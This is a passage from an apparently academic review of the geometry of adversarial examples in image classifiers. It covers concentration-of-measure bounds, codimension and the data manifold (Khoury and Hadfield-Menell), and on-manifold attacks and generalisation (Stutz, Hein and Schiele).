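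Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar result for images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Both results become vacuous if the data lie on a thin manifold, because the density there is infinite. They suggested thickening the manifold with a little noise so that the theorem applies again. They also argued that the number of pixels does not itself determine vulnerability. They proved that, for every possible classifier, the perturbation an attacker needs on enlarged MNIST images grows in proportion to the image width, as Tanay and Griffin had found for linear SVMs. CIFAR-10 has slightly fewer dimensions than MNIST enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels, yet their networks were far more vulnerable on it. They attributed this at least partly to CIFAR-10 images being more varied and spread out.

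Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, proved a theorem that does apply to thin manifolds. They assumed that a generator turns random numbers into an image, and that moving those numbers by some distance moves the image by at most L times that distance. If the classes are fairly balanced, a perturbation of length 2L that stays on the generator's surface can change any classifier's answer for at least 83 percent of images.

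This limit depends on k, not on the number of pixels. With images scaled to a typical length of about √k and L = 1, the perturbation is 2 percent of the image's length for k = 10,000, 20 percent for k = 100 and 40 percent for k = 25. Most estimates of k for image datasets are below 100, so if they are right, the theorem does not show that small on-manifold adversarial examples are inevitable.

Fawzi and colleagues also showed that any classifier can be modified to be at least half as robust to arbitrary perturbations as it is to perturbations that stay on the manifold. Suppose no on-manifold perturbation shorter than r changes the label of an image x. Build a second classifier that moves every input to the nearest point on the manifold and gives it the first classifier's label for that point. If an attacker shifts x by a distance d, the nearest manifold point is at most d from the shifted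 image, so it is at most 2d from x. The attacker therefore needs a perturbation of at least r/2 to change the label. This construction is an idealised version of Defense-GAN that requires a perfect model of the manifold and a perfect search for the nearest point.

The isoperimetric argument also applies to the space around the manifold. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) uses it to study errors on noisy inputs. Gaussian noise fills all n dimensions, whatever the shape of the data, and most of it leads off the manifold. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel makes a network misclassify an image 1 percent of the time, then at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.1 × 2.33, or 0.23, of an error. For CIFAR-10, the noise itself has a length of about 5.5, so even rare errors under random noise imply errors within a much shorter distance.

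*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses the isoperimetric inequality for rotations to prove that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples. The theorem applies to networks before training, so it cannot explain what they learn from a data manifold.

### Data that escape the limits

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, replied that these limits need not apply to data packed into a very small part of the input space. They call such data "concentrated", which is different from having concentration of measure. For example, data spread evenly throughout a high-dimensional input space have strong concentration of measure but are not "concentrated" in this sense, because no small part of the space holds most of the data.

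They proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in their sense. For the classifier to resist perturbations of length ε, nearly all of that class's data must lie at least ε inside the region assigned to it. In high dimensions, removing even a thin outer layer from a region removes nearly all of its volume. If the input space is an n-dimensional ball of radius 1, at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of the region's volume remains. For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.01, that is about 4 parts in 100 trillion. A thin manifold easily meets this condition because it has no volume.

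Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier exists if each class is concentrated and also separated from the others. Concentration alone is not enough, since two classes could be packed into the same small region. In their example on a sphere, one class lies within 0.1 of a chosen point, and the other is spread evenly over the rest. The density of the first class rises steeply towards the point, so that a sample's distance from it is equally likely to take any value up to 0.1. A perturbation of 0.01 can therefore move only about a tenth of that class across the boundary, however many dimensions the sphere has. The guarantee of Shafahi and colleagues is vacuous here because the density is unbounded.

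Pal and colleagues say that their result does not contradict the earlier theorems, which still hold for data that are spread out enough. The concentric spheres also meet Pal and colleagues' condition, because each sphere has zero volume and the gap between them is 0.3. The classifier with its boundary at radius 1.15 therefore resists every perturbation shorter than 0.15. The theorem of Gilmer and colleagues applies only to classifiers that make errors on the sphere. Neither result provides a way to train a network that makes no such errors.

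Whether such limits apply to photographs is an empirical question. Gilmer and colleagues found that MNIST probably isn't like the spheres. They constructed a flat-sided error region that contained 1 percent of the digits but was on average 6.59 away from a digit. An ordinary convolutional network had a slightly lower error rate, 0.7 percent, but its errors were on average only 1.3 away. So the error rate alone does not account for how vulnerable MNIST networks are. A second region, placed along a direction in which the digits hardly vary, contained 0.01 percent of them but was on average only 0.084 away. This closely resembles the boundary tilting that Tanay and Griffin described.

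Later estimates for photographs agree. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) found that, in most settings, the best robust models were still far from the limit that concentration of measure implies. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) estimated that, for CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, concentration would allow an imperfect classifier to be right on more than 93 percent of images under attack. The paper did not build such a classifier, and one may be very hard to learn. But the estimate is good evidence that concentration of measure is not the main reason for vulnerability on CIFAR-10. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also concludes that the sphere bound probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

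### Thick spheres and thin manifolds

The spheres experiment refutes the claim that adversarial examples are always off the manifold. It provides much less evidence about manifolds with far fewer dimensions than the space around them, because each sphere has k = 499 dimensions in a space of n = 500, a codimension of 1. On average, a random perturbation has 99.8 percent of its squared length along the sphere, compared with about 4 percent along the manifold in the autoencoder model of CIFAR-10 that Shamir and colleagues used. A sphere has only one off-manifold direction, the radial one, so the experiment cannot show what a network does when there are thousands.

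The experiment also does not show that the nearest errors are on the manifold. In random directions, the ReLU network's boundary was close to the ideal radius of 1.15, so a typical point on the inner sphere could cross it by moving about 0.15 straight outward. This is slightly less than the 0.18 the attack needed along the sphere.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell object that Gilmer and colleagues under-sampled the spheres. If so, the errors may be ordinary failures to generalise to parts of the manifold with no training data. The spheres were certainly under-sampled, since it would take more than 10³⁰ training points to have one within a distance of 1 of every point on the inner sphere, and the network had 50 million for both spheres. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue that adversarial examples also exist when a network classifies the whole manifold perfectly, and they studied densely sampled manifolds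 to show this.

But the quadratic network learned a perfect boundary from a similarly sparse sample, so under-sampling alone does not explain the errors. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that needs only a modest amount of data. It links any two points whose distance is below a threshold slightly above 1.41. Nearly all pairs on the inner sphere are linked, while points on the outer sphere, typically about 1.84 apart, remain isolated. A new point's links then reveal its class, even after an attack. The errors therefore came from both sparse data and a network whose design did not favor a round boundary.

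For real images, the results in lower dimensions may be more relevant. At n = 90, the attack found no errors on the spheres, which have 89 dimensions, more than most estimates of k for image datasets. But the spheres are easier to learn than real images, since they are perfectly smooth and the networks trained on millions of points. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and its manifold is probably far more complicated.

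Kindermans and Staats used images of curves in their experiment partly because people can classify them but cannot tell the two spheres apart in high dimensions. Their network made more ordinary errors than the sphere networks, yet attacks along the manifold had little effect. Its errors were concentrated near the true boundary between the classes rather than spread close to all the data. About 53 percent of misclassified test images were very close to that boundary, compared with 6 percent of all test images. Errors on the spheres cannot be explained this way, because the true boundary never touches the data.

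## Codimension and the space around the data (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018)

The concentric spheres have only one off-manifold direction, whereas Khoury and Hadfield-Menell studied manifolds with hundreds. They borrowed tools from manifold reconstruction, which recovers the shape of a surface from points sampled on it. They argued that a classifier can learn to label the whole data manifold correctly while almost all of the space just around the manifold remains unconstrained.

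### The tube, the decision axis and the reach

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell modeled each class as lying on its own manifold. The ε-tube around a manifold is the set of all points within distance ε of it. For a curve in three-dimensional space, the tube is shaped like a rope with the curve running through its center. The tube has all n dimensions of the input space, however few the manifold has.

A classifier is robust at ε if it correctly labels every point in every class's tube. This is stricter than the usual test, which perturbs a fixed set of test images, because the attacker may start from any point on the manifold.

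The decision axis is the ideal boundary between the classes. A point is on it if a ball growing around the point touches two classes at the same moment when it first touches the data. If the classes are two parallel planes, the axis is the plane halfway between them. The reach is the shortest distance from the data to the decision axis, which is half the shortest distance between two classes.

If ε is smaller than the reach, the tubes of different classes do not overlap, and the decision axis classifies every point in them correctly. So a robust classifier exists whenever there is a gap between the classes. Most of the paper is about whether training finds such a classifier from a limited number of examples.

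### How little of the tube the balls fill

Adversarial training with a limit of ε teaches the network the right labels inside balls of radius ε around the training points. The central theorem compares the volume of these balls with the volume of the tube. For N training points on a k-dimensional manifold of volume V, the balls fill a share of the tube no greater than

[ π^(k/2) · Γ((n − k)/2 + 1) / Γ(n/2 + 1) ] · N · εᵏ / V,

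where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The theorem requires ε to be small enough that the tube does not run into itself. If k, N and ε stay fixed, the share falls towards zero as the codimension grows, roughly in proportion to 1/(n − k)^(k/2).

The case of a flat two-dimensional sheet is easy to work out. Place the training points on a square grid, spaced so that no point of the sheet is further than ε from one of them. Each grid square then has an area of 2ε², and there is one training point per square. Above every point of the square, the tube extends a distance ε in all n − 2 perpendicular directions, so the square's part of the tube has a volume of 2ε² times that of an (n − 2)-dimensional ball of radius ε. The training point contributes one n-dimensional ball. An n-dimensional ball of radius 1 has 2π/n times the volume of an (n − 2)-dimensional one, so the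 share is at most

(2π/n) · ε² / (2ε²) = π/n.

That is 31 percent for n = 10 and 0.6 percent for n = 500. The balls still cover the entire sheet for every n.

Almost all of the missing volume lies at the outer edge of the tube. In a 498-dimensional ball, half of the volume is in the outermost 0.14 percent of the radius. A point that far from the sheet is inside a training ball only if a training point lies within about 5 percent of ε of the spot directly beneath it.

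The result therefore depends heavily on the balls and the tube having the same radius. Suppose the balls have a radius of 1 and the sheet measures 20 by 20. About 1,100 training points are enough to cover the tube out to a distance of 0.9, whether the space has 10 dimensions or 10,000. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved a lower bound on the number needed to cover it out to 1, which grows with the dimension n and is about 32,000 at n = 502. An attacker who has to stay even slightly inside the radius used in training gains much less from high codimension than the shrinking volume suggests.

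### Nearest neighbours and idealised adversarial training

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training point. Each training point's Voronoi cell is the region closer to it than to any other training point. When the training points are dense, these cells are long and thin and stretch away from the manifold in the normal directions, so the correct labels extend off the manifold without extra training.

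Khoury and Hadfield-Menell turned this into a guarantee. Let R be the reach, and suppose that every point on a class manifold is within δ of a training point of the same class. A point in the tube is at most ε from its own manifold, so it is at most ε + δ from a training point with the right label. It is at least 2R − ε from every other class. The nearest-neighbour classifier is therefore right everywhere in the tube if ε + δ ≤ 2R − ε, or

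δ ≤ 2(R − ε).

They compared this with an idealised form of adversarial training. The idealised learner is correct within a distance R of every training point and may behave arbitrarily everywhere else. To be sure of the right label, a point in the tube must be within R of a training point, which requires

δ ≤ R − ε.

The idealised learner thus needs training points twice as close together. On a k-dimensional manifold, halving the spacing takes about 2ᵏ times as many points. For two parallel flat sheets, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell worked out the exact requirements and proved that the ratio between the numbers of points is at least 2^(k/2), which is 2 for k = 2 and more than 1,000 for k = 20.

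They described this as inefficiency "in high codimensions", but the ratio depends only on k. The balls in this comparison have radius R, which is larger than ε, so adding off-manifold dimensions does not change the ratio. The comparison is a good argument for nearest neighbours when k is large, but it does not support the claim that codimension causes adversarial examples.

Later work found a sampling gap that affects every learning algorithm. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, constructed inputs in which every coordinate but one is +1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule determines the label from those values. The last coordinate is tiny, but its sign always matches the label. An ordinary classifier can read off that sign, but an attacker can erase it, so a robust classifier has to learn the rule, which amounts to memorising a separate answer for every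 combination of values. With 50,000 training examples, 23 coordinates are enough to keep the average robust accuracy of any algorithm below 51 percent. The difficulty comes from the number of dimensions in which the data vary, not from the codimension. In their experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, more training data reliably improved robustness.

### Different boundaries for different norms

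The decision axis depends on how one measures distance. For two concentric spheres, the L2 axis is the sphere halfway between them. Under L-infinity, a ball is a cube, so Khoury and Hadfield-Menell placed a cube on the north pole of the inner sphere and enlarged it until its corners touched the outer sphere. In high dimensions, a cube's corners are much farther from its centre than its faces are, so they reach the outer sphere while the cube is still small. The cube's centre, which lies on the L-infinity axis, is therefore close to the inner sphere. For the 500-dimensional spheres that Gilmer and colleagues used, the formula puts the centre 0.033 from the inner sphere, whereas the halfway sphere is 0.15 away.

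A classifier that learns the ideal boundary for L-infinity can be weak against L2 attacks. Other researchers had found that the accuracy of Madry's robust MNIST network dropped to 35 percent under L2 attacks, and had attributed this to overfitting to the L-infinity norm. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell replied that the network had "performed exactly as intended". When they trained networks on concentric spheres to resist L-infinity attacks, those networks also became less robust to L2 attacks as the dimension grew.

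They concluded that, in general, no single boundary can be optimally robust in all norms, but their example of the spheres does not prove this. Under L-infinity, the shortest step from either sphere to the halfway sphere is 0.15/√500, or about 0.0067, at points where all the coordinates are equal in size. No boundary can have a larger worst-case margin, because the spheres are only twice that far apart at those points. The halfway sphere is therefore optimal by this measure in both norms. The trade-off appears only if the boundary follows the L-infinity axis everywhere, including near the poles.

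The choice of norm still matters a great deal in practice. *Auto-ART* (2026) evaluated ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, and reported an average worst-case gap across norms of 23.5 percentage points.

### Circles and planes with added dimensions

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell created two datasets in which they could change the codimension without changing the data. Testing the causal claim about codimension requires this kind of experiment.

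The first dataset, CIRCLES, has two classes on concentric circles with radii of 1 and 3, so the reach is 1. The training set has 1,000 random points on each circle. To raise the codimension, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell added coordinates that are zero for every point. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 100 units and attacked them with FGSM and with the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps. Robustness, averaged over 20 retrainings, fell steadily as the codimension rose.

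The networks were large enough for the task. A ReLU network's decision boundary consists of flat pieces. In the plane, separating the two circles takes at least three straight segments, and keeping a margin of 0.9 around both takes at least eight. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that, for concentric spheres, the number of flat regions a highly robust network needs grows exponentially with the dimension, but adding coordinates does not raise the dimension of the circles themselves.

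Codimension therefore did affect these networks, probably through the mechanism described earlier for two-layer networks whose data lie in a flat subspace. In that mechanism, the weights attached to the added coordinates keep their random starting values, so each new coordinate gives the attacker another random weight to exploit. If those weights started at zero, the codimension would make no difference.

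A nearest-neighbour classifier classified almost all of the same adversarial examples correctly. This was a lenient test, because the attack had targeted the networks instead. But the circles are sampled densely enough for the guarantee to cover any perturbation up to a length of about 0.95.

The second dataset, PLANES, consists of two parallel flat squares, 20 units wide and 2 units apart, so the reach is again 1. The 450 training points lie on a grid, and every point on the squares is within 1 of a training point. The test points are at the centres of the grid cells, as far from the training points as possible. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained adversarially, using PGD with an L2 limit of 1. BIM still found adversarial examples within that limit, and it needed smaller perturbations as the codimension rose.

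The nearest-neighbour classifier made no errors on PLANES at any codimension. This is unsurprising, because if the two grids line up, every training point has a counterpart directly opposite in the other grid, and the nearest-neighbour boundary is exactly the halfway plane. A single pair of opposite training points would give the same boundary.

They then increased the number of training points to 1,682 and again to 6,498, each time halving the largest distance to a training point. This made the adversarially trained networks more robust, mainly in low codimension. In any codimension, however, the idealised learner would have resisted every perturbation shorter than 0.87 with 1,682 points and 0.97 with 6,498. The real networks improved so little in high codimension that they were probably making errors inside the balls on which they had trained.

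An appendix to the paper suggests why. In a two-dimensional version of PLANES, adversarial training had made the gradient almost vanish around the data. PGD stalled there, while FGSM and BIM, which don't depend on the size of the gradient, still reached the boundary. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell concluded that the network had overfitted to PGD. The volume theorem does not describe this failure of the training method.

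### How real networks behave outside the balls

The argument against adversarial training assumes that the idealised learner may give any label at all outside the balls. Real networks do much better. In a follow-up paper, *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019) reported accuracy under attack on PLANES, averaged over a range of perturbation sizes. Ordinary adversarial training scored 0.94 in codimension 10 and 0.87 in codimension 500. If the training set was again the 450-point grid, each test point was exactly 1 from its nearest training points, so any perpendicular step took it outside every ball, yet the networks still classified most of the perturbed points correctly.

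Photographs provide evidence on a much larger scale. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench classifies 75.28 percent of test images correctly under attack at 8/255. Very few test images are close enough to a training image for balls of that radius around the two to overlap, so a network that behaved arbitrarily outside the balls around the training images would get almost none of the attacked test images right.

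In the 2019 paper, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also tried to improve adversarial training by replacing the balls with Voronoi cells. The attacker may then move a training point anywhere that is closer to its original position than to any training point of another class. On PLANES, this raised the scores to 0.99 and 0.92. On MNIST, the average accuracy under attack rose from 0.67 to 0.81. However, training with larger balls for longer reached 0.76, so most of the improvement may have come from training on larger perturbations. On CIFAR-10, both methods scored 0.29, and the Voronoi version was less accurate on clean images. The CIFAR-10 results therefore give no sign that the shape of the training region limits robustness on photographs.

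### The angle between perturbations and the manifold

Shamir and colleagues credited the 2018 paper with using geometric arguments to show that adversarial examples leave the manifold. The direct evidence for this is a measurement on CIRCLES, since the volume theorem only describes where a classifier could go wrong. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell computed FGSM perturbations of length 1 and measured the angle between each one and the normal space, which contains all the directions perpendicular to the circle. A perturbation at an angle of zero leads straight off the manifold.

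Khoury and Hadfield-Menell reported the share of perturbations within 10 degrees of the normal space but gave no baseline for random directions, which can be calculated. A circle has only one on-manifold direction, so a perturbation is within 10 degrees of the normal space if its on-manifold part is less than sin 10°, or about 0.17, of its length. In two dimensions every angle is equally likely, so a random direction has a 10/90 chance of being that close. In 501 dimensions the on-manifold part of a random direction is typically only about 0.045 of its length, so almost every direction is within 10 degrees of the normal space.

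| Codimension | FGSM perturbations within 10° of the normal space | Random directions within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

In codimensions 1 and 10, the perturbations pointed off the manifold far more often than random directions would. In codimension 100, the difference was small. In codimension 500, where the off-manifold claim should be most relevant, the perturbations showed no preference for normal directions. About 7 percent of them ran partly along the circle, at more than 10 degrees from the normal space, compared with about 0.01 percent of random directions.

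Even the result in codimension 1 does not show that the networks had a flaw. The only normal direction there is radial, which leads towards or away from the other circle. A perfect classifier, with its boundary halfway between the circles, would also have a radial gradient, so all of its perturbations would have an angle of zero. The measurement cannot distinguish perturbations towards the other class from perturbations into space unrelated to either class.

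### Nearest neighbours on handwritten digits

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also compared nearest neighbours with Madry's robust network on MNIST, where the manifold is unknown. They tested both on adversarial examples generated against the network using BIM under L-infinity. Up to ε = 0.3, the limit used to train the network, the two classifiers did about equally well. At ε = 0.5, the nearest-neighbour classifier still classified 78 percent of the examples correctly, while the network got none right. This comparison favours nearest neighbours, since the attack was aimed at the network.

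They therefore designed an attack on the nearest-neighbour classifier, which moves a digit away from nearby training digits of its own class and towards those of other classes. The attack fooled the nearest-neighbour classifier but not the network. Many of the altered digits had also begun to look like the wrong class to people. Most people would read one of them as an 8, but the network labelled it a 0 with 91 percent confidence, so by human standards its label should have changed.

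An attack designed by hand can miss the smallest perturbation that works. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019) calculated this perturbation exactly for nearest-neighbour classifiers. For each training image of another class, they looked for the shortest perturbation that brings the input closer to that image than to every training image of the input's own class. For L2, each search is a convex problem that can be solved exactly, and the shortest perturbation found across all the searches is the smallest that works. They found that, on the simple images of MNIST and FashionMNIST, a nearest-neighbour classifier had a lower error rate under this strongest possible attack than a convolutional network had under attack.

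### From circles to photographs

The manifolds in the controlled experiments have one or two dimensions, and Khoury and Hadfield-Menell did not measure a manifold for any natural images. Later work partly fills the gap between these experiments and photographs.

Haldar and colleagues (2024) replaced the arbitrary learner with fully trained two-layer ReLU networks. In their model, the data form clusters, and each cluster has a random shift in all n dimensions. The shift is irrelevant to the true signal, but it differs between clusters, so training gives it some weight in the network's output, which an attacker can exploit. They proved that as the codimension grows, the L-infinity size of the off-manifold perturbation needed to fool the network falls towards zero. Its L2 size levels off at a bound similar to or somewhat above the one for on-manifold perturbations. The theorem supports the codimension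 argument much more clearly for L-infinity attacks than for L2 attacks.

They also tested the idea on images. Adding a grey border to MNIST digits adds pixels that never vary, and networks trained on the bordered digits were easier to fool, although the effect levelled off under L2. They then trained networks to tell dogs from churches in photographs 64, 128 and 320 pixels wide. The estimated dimension of the data stayed between 21 and 23 with the neighbour-distance method. The networks were about 99 percent accurate at every size, but those for larger images were more vulnerable to L-infinity attacks. Part of this follows from the choice of norm, because the same limit per pixel allows an L2 perturbation five times as long at 320 pixels as at 64.

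The reach of real image classes is also unknown, but measured distances between images put an upper limit on it. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, searched for the closest pair of training images from different classes. The L-infinity distance was 0.737 for MNIST, 0.212 for CIFAR-10 and, after they removed a few duplicates and very noisy images, 0.094 for SVHN. The reach is at most half this distance, and may be less because unseen images could be closer together. For CIFAR-10, half the distance is 0.106, more than three times the usual attack limit of 8/255, or 0.031. If the classes are that far apart, there is a classifier that is both perfectly accurate and robust.

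The available images may not be enough to learn such a classifier. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) notes that the robustness claim for nearest neighbours holds "under certain assumptions", and photographs do not meet one of these, dense sampling. Even with a reach of 0.106, the guarantee for CIFAR-10 would require every possible image to have a training image of the same class within 2 × (0.106 − 0.031), or 0.15, in every pixel value. Yang and colleagues compared each test image with the training images of the other classes, about 450 million pairs, and the closest pair was 0.220 apart. Images of the same class are probably somewhat closer to each other, but it is very unlikely that most of them have a neighbour within 0.15. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are far too sparse for the guarantee to apply.

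## Adversarial examples on a learned image manifold (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019)

The 2018 experiments on spheres, circles and planes used exact manifolds, but not images. Stutz, Hein and Schiele asked similar questions about images of letters, digits, clothes and faces in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018), which appeared at a computer vision conference in 2019.

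Stutz, Hein and Schiele began by saying that the "manifold assumption", their name for the off-manifold claim, had replaced rare pockets and linearity as the explanation of adversarial examples. But they knew of only one earlier paper with experimental evidence for it, *PixelDefend*, whose likelihood scores also flagged harmless noise. This count omits the angles that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell had measured on circles shortly before. Gilmer and colleagues had also found errors on the spheres themselves, which made the assumption look questionable.

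Stutz and colleagues made four claims:

- Ordinary adversarial examples leave the data manifold.
- Adversarial examples also exist on the manifold.
- Robustness to on-manifold adversarial examples is essentially generalisation, meaning accuracy on new data.
- Robustness to ordinary adversarial examples is independent of generalisation.

The paper words its claim of independence more strongly in some places than in others. A section heading uses "independent", the text below it uses "mostly independent", and the abstract describes the two only as "not necessarily contradicting goals".

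### A dataset with a known manifold and three without

Stutz and colleagues created a dataset called FONTS, which contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. For each letter in each typeface, a program made 112 images of 28 × 28 pixels by randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letter. Six numbers specify each transformation, two each for the shift and shear and one each for the scale and rotation. The images of each letter in each typeface therefore lie on their own six-dimensional surface in 784-dimensional space, which makes 10,000 surfaces in all. The program is differentiable, so gradient descent can adjust the six numbers.

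They also used three datasets whose manifolds are unknown: EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters in the style of MNIST; FashionMNIST; and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs that they labelled as male or female. To approximate the manifolds, they trained a separate VAE-GAN, which combines an autoencoder with a GAN, on each class. Each encoder compresses an image into ten numbers, which the decoder turns back into an image. A third network learns to tell real images from decoded ones, which pushes the decoder towards realistic output.

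The classifiers were mostly small convolutional networks. Stutz and colleagues trained five networks at each training-set size, from 250 to 40,000 images, to control how well the networks generalised.

### The distance from ordinary adversarial examples to the manifold

The ordinary attack was PGD with an L-infinity limit of 0.3, and it stopped as soon as the label changed. On FONTS, Stutz and colleagues then looked for the image on the manifold closest to the adversarial example x̃. They kept the letter and typeface fixed and adjusted the six numbers z to minimise

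‖dec(z) − x̃‖₂,

where dec is the program that draws the letter. The closest image was almost always the original test image. The distance to the manifold was therefore about equal to the length of the perturbation, and they concluded that adversarial examples leave the manifold "in an almost orthogonal direction".

For EMNIST they approximated the manifold around each test image x by a flat subspace. They took the 50 nearest neighbours of the adversarial example, x₁ to x₅₀, and projected the perturbation onto the space spanned by the differences xᵢ − x. The distance to this subspace was again about equal to the length of the perturbation. The results on FashionMNIST were similar.

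They did not compare these distances with those for random perturbations, but that baseline is easy to calculate. On FONTS, k/n is 6/784, or 0.8 percent, so the off-manifold part of a random perturbation is about 99.6 percent as long as the whole perturbation. For the 50-dimensional subspace on EMNIST, it is about 97 percent as long. Random noise would therefore also leave the manifold almost at a right angle. The measurements support the claim that adversarial examples are off the manifold, but they don't show that adversarial perturbations point off the manifold more than random ones do.

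The same applies to the paper's stronger statement that adversarial examples have zero probability under the data distribution. Some background pixels in EMNIST never vary, so any image that changes even one of them, for example by adding a faint dot in the corner, has zero probability.

In *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele gave a theoretical reason to expect more than chance. Suppose training has made the expected loss g constant on the manifold near x. Then g does not change along any tangent direction v, so

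∇g(x) · v = 0,

and the gradient is exactly perpendicular to the manifold. An attack that follows the gradient would start straight off it, with an on-manifold share of zero instead of 0.8 percent. On FONTS, the distances to the manifold would then be 100 percent of the perturbation's length rather than 99.6 percent, a difference too small to see in the histograms they published.

The assumption is also strong. If the loss were exactly constant along the manifold around x, no on-manifold adversarial examples would exist nearby, but the paper later finds some. In a real network the loss is only roughly constant, and a slight slope along the manifold can still matter if the slope away from it is also slight.

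A more recent finding by Hasanebrahimi and colleagues is consistent with the distances. In CLIP's internal representations, they found that adversarial images have a larger share of their energy than clean images do in the directions that clean images rarely use, though random noise might have the same effect.

### Attacks that search the generator's inputs

An on-manifold attack needs a rule for what counts as a mistake, because moving along the manifold can turn a 5 into a 6. Stutz and colleagues required the original label to remain the most probable one. In symbols, x̃ is an on-manifold adversarial example for an image with label y if the classifier gives it a different label although

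p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other label y′.

The attack has three steps. The encoder turns the image into its numbers z. PGD then searches for a small change ζ to those numbers that maximises

loss(f(dec(z + ζ)), y), with no entry of ζ larger than 0.3.

Finally, the decoder turns z + ζ into an image. On FONTS, the six transformation numbers replace the encoder's output. With the learned generators, each of the ten numbers must also stay between −2 and 2.

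The attack found on-manifold adversarial examples in all four datasets, though they were much harder to find than ordinary ones. The changes had a recognisable meaning. On FONTS, the letter moved or turned. One attack on EMNIST removed the tail of an 8, and one on FashionMNIST removed the collar of a pullover. On EMNIST, the on-manifold examples were closer to the 50-neighbour subspace than ordinary adversarial examples were.

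The rate of these errors depends heavily on how far the attacker may move. When Stutz and colleagues limited the L2 length of ζ to 0.3 in their supplementary experiments, the attack succeeded on at most a few percent of EMNIST digits and about a tenth of FashionMNIST images. A version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which penalises long steps but does not forbid them, succeeded on roughly half or more of the images in each dataset.

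### On-manifold errors and test error

Stutz and colleagues argued that an on-manifold adversarial example is just a generalisation error, because it could have appeared in the test set. This is partly true by definition, but they also found that the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell along with the test error as the training set grew. The relationship was clear on FONTS and EMNIST and weaker on FashionMNIST, where the generated images were less realistic.

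Test error, however, is an average over the manifold, while an attack looks for the worst point in a neighbourhood. When the manifold has many dimensions, test error can be low even though attacks still succeed, as Gilmer and colleagues found on spheres. Random images cover each neighbourhood much better in six or ten dimensions, so the close relationship that Stutz and colleagues found may not hold on manifolds with more dimensions.

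If on-manifold errors are generalisation errors, training on them should improve accuracy on new data. Stutz and colleagues tested this with on-manifold adversarial training. On FONTS, it reduced the test error considerably, especially with few training images. The benefit was smaller on EMNIST and disappeared on FashionMNIST. On those datasets, they then replaced the generator with the six transformations from FONTS and let the attacker choose the worst shift, shear, scale and rotation for each image. This restored the benefit and worked better than applying the same transformations at random.

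Later results on larger datasets are mixed. Xiao and colleagues used the same kind of training with other generators. Accuracy on clean images rose from 74.72 to 78.10 percent on ImageNet, fell from 91.80 to 78.93 percent on CIFAR-10, and hardly changed on MNIST. Stutz and colleagues had warned that the benefit would depend on how realistic the generated images were.

### Ordinary robustness and the amount of training data

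Stutz and colleagues tested other researchers' claim that accuracy and robustness conflict. They kept the network design fixed and changed only the number of training images. More data reduced the test error but barely changed the success rate of ordinary attacks, except under adversarial training, where robustness improved as the test error fell.

For one type of network, the ordinary attack succeeded almost 100 percent of the time, whatever the test error. A success rate that high can hardly rise, so it is a poor test of whether better generalisation harms robustness. On CelebA, Stutz, Hein and Schiele also compared the average size of the perturbations and reached the same conclusion. The experiments support the abstract's cautious wording better than they support the word "independent".

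They also disputed a theoretical argument by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues that no classifier can be both accurate and robust on a certain artificial dataset. Their objection is easier to see in a simpler case, where every member of one class is at 0 and every member of the other is at ε. An attacker who moves a point from 0 to ε can make any accurate classifier change its answer, but the new answer is correct, because only the other class occurs at ε. The attacker in Tsipras and colleagues' argument also moves points to where the other class is more probable. Stutz and colleagues acknowledged that their objection depends on their definition of an adversarial example.

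Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy. Stutz, Hein and Schiele attributed this to the network having to learn noise-like patterns off the manifold in addition to the task itself, which takes more data. On FONTS, an adversarially trained network needed 1.5 to 2 times as many images to match the accuracy of a normally trained one.

### What a learned manifold leaves out and adds

The results on FONTS use the exact manifold, but those on the other datasets depend on how well the generators approximate it. Ten numbers are probably too few to describe real handwriting. The diffusion-model estimates of the dimension of MNIST digits were far higher. If those estimates are roughly right, a ten-dimensional surface misses almost all real digits, and an attack that stays on the surface cannot find the classifier's errors on those digits.

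The attack also starts from the decoder's reconstruction of an image, which differs from the original. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) identifies low dimensionality and reconstruction error as limits on attacks that stay on a generator's surface. Its attack adds the difference between two generated images to the original image. This gives the attacker up to twice as many dimensions, but the result may lie off the generator's surface.

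Learned manifolds also contain unrealistic images. Stutz and colleagues showed misshapen letters from their FONTS generators, and on CelebA most of the on-manifold adversarial examples were not very realistic. When a classifier mislabels such an image, the image may lie off the true manifold even though the generator can produce it.

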